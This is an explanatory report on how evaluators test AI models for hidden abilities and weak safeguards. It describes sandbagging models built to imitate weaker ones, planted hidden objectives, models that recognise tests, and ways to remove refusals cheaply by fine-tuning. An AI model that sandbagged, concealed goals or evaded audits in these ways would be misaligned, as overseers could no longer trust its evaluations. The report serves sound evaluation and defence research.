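| Oak | Trained the same Llama to fail only at hacking puzzles, and to overuse double negatives | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Trained a model to overuse double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
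| Maple | Trained a model to switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded the 8-billion Llama with layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model in five correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

**Black-box methods.** Reading transcripts failed on Cedar because the red team had trained it to match the small model's probabilities for every token, so it made similar mistakes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that contained 11, Cedar answered 8 and the real small model answered 6, with similar workings. The benign models also looked suspicious. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's score of about 50% on science questions as a possible deliberate attempt to look average. The blue team distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, although Yew was the trusted small model with padding.

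The blue team also tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses, looking for suspicious jumps in score. Some benign models improved more than Cedar did. The team correctly flagged Oak after it gained 8 points on the hacking puzzles, but had no principled way to tell that gain from a benign model's.

The blue team trained probes on each model's activations while the model played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were higher than the small model's across many tasks, which was the best evidence anyone found in the first phase. But Baobab's double negatives and habit of repeating multiple-choice options also set off the probes, as the red team had intended. Maple's scores looked high too, because the blue team had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The team discarded Oak's probes after they failed a validation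 check. The blue team didn't trust the method enough to act on the Cedar result, so it concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models for many rounds on one correct transcript from a stronger model and kept the version that scored highest. Cedar's scores on every task tried rose above the level its password unlocked, which finally exposed it. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking puzzle, but the researchers later found that this training raised Oak's score by about 36 points.

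Training also produced false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted small model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models improved sharply on tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the moves in the demonstration. Keeping the best-scoring version probably inflated all of these gains. Even Oak's 36-point rise is a poor measure of how much ability it was hiding, because its password raised its score by only 13 points.

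Training on other tasks did not reliably improve a model's hacking. Training Cedar on science questions improved its hacking by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, so the blue team wrongly lowered its suspicion. Oak's password was also very hard to guess, because it was the indentation in the description of its tools. Oak did well when the description used two-space indentation and badly when it used the usual four.

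A small amount of training worked best. A vendor could run this kind of training on its own machines if it let the evaluator choose the examples and test the model at different points in the training. Interpretability gave a partly correct signal that the blue team couldn't trust. After the game, sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to label, revealed some suspicious features, but the researchers disagreed about whether these would have helped. An evaluator with only an ordinary API account would have had the blue team's transcripts and prompts, and Cedar was cleared on that evidence.

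The false alarms matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to accuse a vendor of concealment, but less to one trying to find the most a model can do. Baobab's extra 10 points are real ability that someone could bring out, whether or not it had been hidden. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train on the evaluation task to remove any sandbagging, since removing it is easier than detecting it.

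The game had only two sandbaggers, both made from the same Llama model, and one blue team, so it can't give reliable detection rates. The red team also trained the behaviour directly into the models, so they had no need to reason about it in writing, which may have made detection harder than in real life. In an easier trial game, where the red team made the sandbaggers by prompting a model to underperform and training on the results, the blue team identified one of the two from transcripts and raised no false alarms.

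### Harder test models, and frontier models

Training may also work less well than the game suggests, because password-locked models are fairly easy to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier test models and describes new ones, built in stages to resist first prompting and then training as well. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to hold back could resist reinforcement learning, although training on correct examples quickly recovered the hidden ability.

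Correct examples may be impossible for people to write when the task is open-ended research, or when the model does the task better than any person. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from another model could disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working. For the hardest tasks, even an evaluator with full training access may therefore have to fall back on reinforcement learning, which a model can resist by never producing good answers.

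Another approach alters the model's internals without retraining it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that compares a locked model's internal connections when it answers normally and when the researchers write the opening of its answer, which partly restores the hidden ability. The differences point to attention heads, small components of the network, that may be suppressing the ability. The method needs white-box access, but no password or demonstrations.

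Researchers have also looked for tests that need only queries. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains one from clinical psychology, in which a patient who scores well below chance on a multiple-choice memory test must know the answers to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 correct, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so a score of 10 would be very suspicious. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports a pilot in which small models were told to underperform, and none of the 12 test conditions gave scores significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B instead favoured certain answer positions, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. The test would also miss Cedar, because imitating a weaker model doesn't require avoiding right answers.

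Frontier models can sandbag when told to, but it is less clear whether they do so without being told. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to hit a target score on MMLU. Several closed models underperformed markedly, and models that were better at following instructions were more susceptible. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a model underperformed after being told in its system prompt that a high score would lead to its modification and that it should therefore underperform covertly. Prompts like these test whether a model can sandbag, but provide little evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary evaluation.

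Some results are mildly reassuring. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on coding tasks, then produced correct code anyway. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models can reason explicitly about deliberately underperforming when they know enough about their training. An evaluator who can read the raw reasoning has some chance of catching such plans, at least while models still write them down.

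### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Training can also show what a model might do for a malicious user if it did not refuse. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the imagined attacker as technically skilled, with millions of dollars of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning system, first rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, then training it with a web browser on biology tasks and with a terminal and browser on 264 hacking challenges.

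The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for hacking, since it refused only 0.7% of the time there.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On outside tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

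The models' hacking performance barely improved. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Training on successful examples, or having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four points. Solving 75% of the professional set would take an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

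OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what open-weight models already offered. It hadn't given the rival models the same training, so the comparison understated what they could do and, if anything, overstated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI acknowledged that its training sets were small and its scaffolds simple, so it may not have found the most gpt-oss could do either. Anyone can now try to beat its result, since the original weights are public. If OpenAI ran the same exercise on a closed model, outsiders would have to trust its result or get training access.

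### Is a helpful-only model enough?

A vendor might reasonably argue that a helpful-only model behind an API makes weight access unnecessary here. The best support for this comes from the gpt-oss study, in which Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding a browser. An evaluator with a helpful-only model can have both without touching the weights. In hacking, where gpt-oss hardly ever refused, further training added almost nothing. People who misuse a closed model usually have only API access themselves, so what matters for them is the most the model can do through an API. An evaluator with a week might also learn more by building a better scaffold than by learning to fine-tune an unfamiliar model.

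This works if the model is already performing as well as it can. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively before the experiment, and nobody had trained it to hide its abilities. In the UK AISI study, the blue team trained Cedar and Oak to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on the other tests generally fell too, so Cedar would still have looked like a small model after this training. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities through training, but often with examples much closer to the test questions.

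The vendor also prepares the helpful-only version. This is convenient for an evaluator who trusts the vendor, but a government that wants to check the vendor's claims would be relying on the vendor to supply that version honestly. The most a model can do through the API is also the wrong limit to measure if the government is worried about theft of the weights, or if the vendor sells fine-tuning to its customers.

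With good tools and a large budget, an evaluator using a helpful-only model can probably get close to what an API customer could achieve, provided that the vendor is honest and the model isn't holding back. Queries alone are a poor way to check either condition. A short fine-tuning run on the test task partly checks both, and it costs far less than the fine-tuning OpenAI did on gpt-oss. An office that can't fine-tune can still report its score as a lower bound and state which prompts, tools, budgets and training it used, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks developers to do.

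## Testing whether safety training can be removed

A helpful-only model lets an evaluator measure what a model can do without refusals, but not how hard it would be for someone else to remove them. Governments want to know this partly because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, whether they are a thief or a contractor with a legitimate copy. Some military developers also want to remove certain refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues for removing those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission and keeping the rest. The most ordinary case is an office that unintentionally weakens the safeguards by fine-tuning a commercial model on its own logistics records.

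An evaluator can test safety training by trying to remove it, either through the vendor's fine-tuning service or directly on the weights.

### Testing through a vendor's fine-tuning service

With a fine-tuning service, the vendor keeps the weights. The customer uploads example conversations, which the vendor screens for harmful content, and chooses from the settings the vendor offers. OpenAI's 2023 service offered only one, the number of epochs, or passes through the examples. The vendor trains the model on its own machines, may mix in safety examples, and can test the result before releasing it. The customer then gets a new address for sending prompts, and the vendor's classifiers may still screen the replies.

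An attempt to remove the refusals has to get through all of this. Let a be the chance that the vendor accepts the data, b the chance that the permitted training weakens the refusals, c the chance that the finished model passes the vendor's checks, and d the chance that its harmful replies get past the classifiers. Each assumes that the attempt got through the earlier stages. The chance of success is then

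a · b · c · d.

Only b concerns the weights, and even b depends on the settings the vendor allows. If a is 0.2, b is 0.9, and c and d are both 0.5, then 4.5% of attempts succeed. The success rate is also 4.5% if b is 0.05, the screen accepts 90% of datasets, and there are no other checks. The evaluator would therefore get the same result for a model that nearly always loses its safety training and one that nearly always keeps it. A rejection notice shows where an attempt stopped, but the evaluator still can't tell whether it would otherwise have succeeded.

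Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They tested it on 330 harmful instructions drawn from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of the replies scored 5. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, 88.8% did, and with 100 examples, 91.8% did. The rate rose less for the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat, from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and 80.3% with 50.

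The 88.8% figure describes OpenAI's whole service as it stood in 2023. OpenAI's screening blocked none of the 100 harmful examples, although GPT-4 gave all of them the worst score when the researchers asked it to judge them. If OpenAI had screened uploads with GPT-4, it could have rejected the dataset, and the researchers would have recorded a pass for the same weights. Better screening would not have fully solved the problem, because the researchers also weakened refusals with data that no screening tool flagged. They told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the figures may not describe the service as it ran later.

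Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data can also make a model's safety training look harder to remove than it is. Adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones reduced the share of replies scoring 5 from 91.8% to 23.0%. A vendor could add such examples to every customer's data without disclosing it. An evaluator using the API would then find the safety training fairly hard to remove, but someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them without the safety examples.

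### Testing on the weights

An evaluator with the weights chooses the training data, the number of steps (each a small update to the weights), the learning rate (the size of each update), and which weights to change. It can update all of them, or use LoRA, a method that needs less computing because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It can also skip training and alter the model's activations while it runs. Nobody screens the data or checks the result, so the evaluator has the same options as someone who had stolen the weights.

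This freedom makes the test harder to do well, since an evaluator who tries one poor combination of settings may report a fragile model as robust. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 combinations for each pairing of 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. The limit matters because a model that agrees to everything but has lost most of its knowledge poses little threat. Without it, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%.

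Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The few larger models they tried were no more resistant. For example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under the same attack that took the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

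Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. One method, TAR, trains the model against simulated attacks. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Another method, CRL, preserved the model's general ability but left it about as easy to corrupt with harmful data as the undefended model.

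One experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes close to comparing API-only and weight-level testing. They adjusted two defences to work against a deliberately weakened attack, with no more than 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, then tested the defended models against both the weak and full-strength attacks. Under the weak attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every defended model in the comparison scored at least 0.82. The experiment wasn't meant to imitate a commercial service, but a vendor that limits training and screens out most harmful examples would expose its model to an attack much more like the weak one. An evaluator using that service could measure a harm score of 0.07 for a model that someone with the weights could push to 0.82 or more.

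Developers' claims of tamper resistance also need independent testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that papers proposing defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside teams found that the best ones lasted only several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

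### Unlearning

A developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge, so that the model has nothing useful to give even if it stops refusing. Unlearning tries to do this by training the model further after it has learned the material. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to bring the knowledge back. It measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives results for the best version of the model from each method.

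| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| PullBack and proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
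| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

After representation rerouting, the best of five prompt attacks raised the score by only two points, to 28%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. An evaluator who could only send prompts would reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Two of the five attacks also used gradients, which an ordinary API account doesn't provide. Tampering raised the same model's score to 66%, close to the original 70%. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step recovered more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. Only TAR mostly resisted tampering, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

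Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict how a model would fare against new prompt attacks. On 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private UK AISI prompt attack, which only co-authors affiliated with the institute could access, on 60 of the 65. These results are the best argument for tampering tests on models the public can reach only through an API, because a model that withstands fine-tuning would probably also withstand most prompts, including new ones.

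The evidence for this is narrow because all 65 models came from one 8-billion-parameter model, and 64 of them were eight snapshots from each of eight methods, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. Tampering results also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only modestly, raising the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. In another experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of one attack reliably predicted the success of the other.

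### Filtering the training data

If further training only hides knowledge, a developer might do better never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A more selective version passed some of these documents to a small classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

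They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models' scores on the biology tests stayed low through about 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after training could withstand. If thousands of steps couldn't teach this material to a model that had never seen it, the 16 steps in Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments probably recovered knowledge that was still in the weights.

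The test stopped at 10,000 steps, after two passes through the researchers' data, so nobody knows where the defence would have failed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this isn't much training in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. But they acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it does.

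Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A user with a search engine could find the same passages without the model, so this weakness may matter less than it seems.

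Filtering training data can also limit what a model knows, but it does little to prevent harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models didn't consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts found in only a small share of training documents. Agreeing to harmful requests takes no special facts, so removing documents doesn't prevent it. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained themselves were small, weaker than other open models of similar size, and tested only on multiple-choice questions about biology. It is unknown whether filtering would protect a frontier model.

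### Accidental weakening

Harmless training data can damage safeguards too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of the 330 harmful instructions that got the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, a similar dataset, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so an office that checked only a few topics could miss the damage.

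TamperBench found the same problem in newer models. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on the harm scale after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. Adding safety examples to the training data helps only partly. Qi and colleagues reduced the Alpaca figure from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 such examples, but 1,000 did no better. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't affect the filtered models.

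A government that uses a vendor's fine-tuning service can check whether fine-tuning has removed a model's safety training without access to the weights. It can run the same refusal tests before and after fine-tuning, on the product its staff will use, with the vendor's classifiers in place. A pass means that the product as a whole still refuses, which is what the government needs to know. A contractor acting in bad faith is harder to catch with queries because fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor, as Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

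### Which models a customer can still fine-tune

No one outside OpenAI can run a fine-tuning test on its current frontier models through the public service. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions as the models customers can train on example answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini for training that rewards good answers. GPT-6 Astra is on neither list. Microsoft's *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry* describes a second route through Microsoft's cloud, but it is for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which are already on OpenAI's lists.

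OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. An update of 8 May 2026 to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) announced that new users could no longer join. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying model, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. A government office without an active account can't start testing even the older models this way.

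Closing the fine-tuning service stops customers from using it to remove refusals from OpenAI's models, but it doesn't change how easily someone with the weights could do so. An evaluator who wants to know how long Astra's safety training would last if the weights were stolen now needs OpenAI to offer a private fine-tuning arrangement, run the tampering itself, or provide deeper access. Other vendors set their own rules about which models customers can train.

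### What a pass through the API implies about the weights

Anyone with a model's weights can repeat whatever training the vendor's fine-tuning service performs, and can also do things the service doesn't allow. So if fine-tuning through the service removes the model's refusals, someone with the weights could remove them too. If the refusals survive, this shows only that the evaluator's attempts failed against that model on that date, with that vendor's screening, settings, checks and classifiers in place. That is useful evidence about what the vendor's customers can do, but it doesn't establish a minimum effort for someone who stole the weights, because they wouldn't face the screening or the limits on training.

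A government could reasonably assume, without testing, that safety training is easy to remove. The safeguards failed on every model that Hossain and colleagues tested, whatever its developer or defences, and removing those on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 despite the vendor's screening. The useful questions about theft would then be how capable the helpful-only version is and how well the vendor guards the weights. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models. A closed frontier model might be more resistant, but it would be unwise to rely on that without a test.

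Direct tampering tests are most useful when a vendor claims that its model can't be corrupted, or that filtering has kept dangerous knowledge out of it. O'Brien and colleagues' results make the second claim plausible for specific knowledge, but a few prompts can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that only seems to. Evaluators can check by fine-tuning the model on relevant material and measuring how quickly its scores rise. They could do this through a fine-tuning service if the vendor accepted the data and allowed enough steps. A quick rise would disprove the vendor's claim. If the scores stayed low, the evaluators would still need to know how much fine-tuning the vendor had actually run, and on what data.

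## Auditing a model from its internals

Evaluators who use prompts or fine-tuning judge a model by its output. With deeper access, they can also examine its internal computation, for example to find out whether the model distinguishes a safety test from ordinary use without mentioning it. Every method for doing this needs more than a commercial API normally returns, but some need much less than a copy of the weights.

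### The methods and the access they need

A linear probe is the simplest method. The evaluator runs labelled texts through the model, such as true and false statements, and records the activations at one layer, meaning one stage of the calculation. If h is the list of activation values for a token, training the probe means finding a list of weights w and an offset b that make the score

s = w · h + b

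high for one label and low for the other. Scoring a new text takes very little computing. The evaluator only has to read activations, but it needs good labels. If the false statements in its examples happen to be shorter than the true ones, the probe may learn to detect short statements.

Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and splits each activation into parts:

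h ≈ b + f(1)·d(1) + f(2)·d(2) + …

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the token. Training makes the sum match h as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the f at zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and labels it. Training an SAE takes activations from a very large amount of text. In Llama 3.3 70B, h has 8,192 values per layer, so one layer's activations for a billion tokens fill about 16 terabytes at 16 bits per value. The company Goodfire has published SAEs for that model. For a closed model, an evaluator would have to borrow the vendor's SAE or get access for long enough to train its own.

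Steering changes activations as the model runs. The evaluator picks a direction v, often by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario", and removes a multiple of it:

h′ = h − α·v

If the behaviour changes, the direction plays some part in causing it, which a probe can't show. If α is too small, the behaviour doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

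Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. To a first approximation, a feature with strength f contributes f · ∂y/∂f to an output score y, so the evaluator needs gradients. Circuit tracing repeats the estimate back through the layers and draws the result as a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator and relied more on its own result.

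The same paper introduces natural language autoencoders (NLAs). One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation closer to the original, so the text has to carry information about the original, which an auditor can then read. Both parts start out as copies of the audited model, so the auditor needs either the weights or an NLA that the vendor has trained.

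Comparing snapshots, which are versions saved at different points in training, can show what training changed. An evaluator can do this by querying each version, or can compare their activations. It can also magnify the difference by sampling from altered logits:

z′(i) = z_new(i) + α·(z_new(i) − z_old(i)).

Amplifying the difference between a model before and after training multiplies each token's probability in the newer model by (p_new/p_old)^α, where p_old and p_new are its probabilities before and after training, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 1, a token whose probability rose from 1% to 5% during training has a probability of about 22% in the amplified model, so evaluators need far fewer samples to find a rare new behavior.

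| Method | Question it can help answer | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Is a property we have labelled present here? | Reading activations, plus labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts are active on this text? | Reading activations on a very large body of text, or the vendor's SAE |
| Natural language autoencoder | What does this activation encode, in words? | Weights to train it from, or the vendor's finished tool with activations |
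| Steering | Does this direction affect behaviour? | Writing to activations during a run |
| Attribution and circuit tracing | Which features led to this output? | Gradients, usually with an SAE or a similar set of features |
| Snapshot comparison | What did training change? | Queries to two versions; full token probabilities to amplify differences; activations to compare features |

The table gives what each method needs in order to run, which says little about how often it finds a hidden fault.

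### The hidden-objectives audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted a concealed goal in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and asked four teams to find it. The goal was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. Some were harmless, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but others were harmful, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor.

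Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access, without the training data, and failed. Because the fourth team lacked both, the game can't show whether weight-level access or the training data made the difference.

Later work that replaced the human teams with AI agents partly separates the two. Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that an agent could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way of searching the training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the text from the first stage of training and a search tool, the agents often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. NLAs gave no extra benefit there.

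NLAs helped when the agent had no training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found passages that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. SAEs trained on general text didn't reliably help in any set-up.

The fourth team might well have won with an API and a searchable copy of the training data, which is outside-the-box access that a vendor could grant without giving up the weights. But the search was easy because the invented documents spelled out the misbehaviour, and a commercial vendor's data is unlikely to be as explicit. The NLA result was also helped by the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature, a choice a real auditor couldn't make so easily. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned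 individual biases but never the idea of reward models behind them.

### AuditBench

Tests on one model with one hidden behaviour give little basis for choosing auditing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team trained half of the models on example conversations and half on invented documents describing the behaviour. It then trained all of them not to confess, half with a milder method and half with a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

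The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made 10 guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent ran 16 times on each model in each of 13 set-ups.

Three of the tools change the format of a conversation. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply, user-turn sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and raw text completion drops the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

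| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or raw text completion, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

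The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into likely next words) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool, black-box or white-box, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

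The averages hide some large differences. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the user mentioned specific legislation. On one of these models, ordinary chat found the behaviour in 1 run of 16. SAEs raised that to 8 and activation oracles to 14, but scaffolded prefilling and text completion each reached 15. None of the white-box tools helped with the bias towards Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user-turn sampling found it in 14 or 15 runs of 16, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic when asked to write as a user.

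Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that interpretability tools give stronger assurance about what a model knows and can do. AuditBench offers limited support for this. The auditing agent often failed to use evidence in a tool's output. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering hurt the audits by making models falsely admit to misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated.

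A stronger agent might make better use of the white-box tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. All the main results come from one base model with deliberately planted behaviours. A model that learned not to confess also poses a different problem from one that imitates a weaker model, as Cedar did in the UK AISI auditing game.

The three best tools are black-box, but a government may not be able to run them through a commercial chat API. These APIs usually format the conversation themselves, so a customer may be unable to make the model write the user's turn or continue raw text. A vendor could allow both without revealing any internals, and judging by the AuditBench results, this would be more useful than access to activations.

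### Models that recognise a test

Auditors may need a model's internals more when it behaves well because it has recognised the test. This evaluation awareness is verbalised if the model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test. It is unverbalised if the recognition affects the model's activations, and perhaps its behaviour, but never appears in the text. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, and describes models searching for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

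To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and keep the rest of the test the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). An evaluator could repeat this without access to the model's activations, but would need an interface for rewriting the model's reasoning partway through a run.

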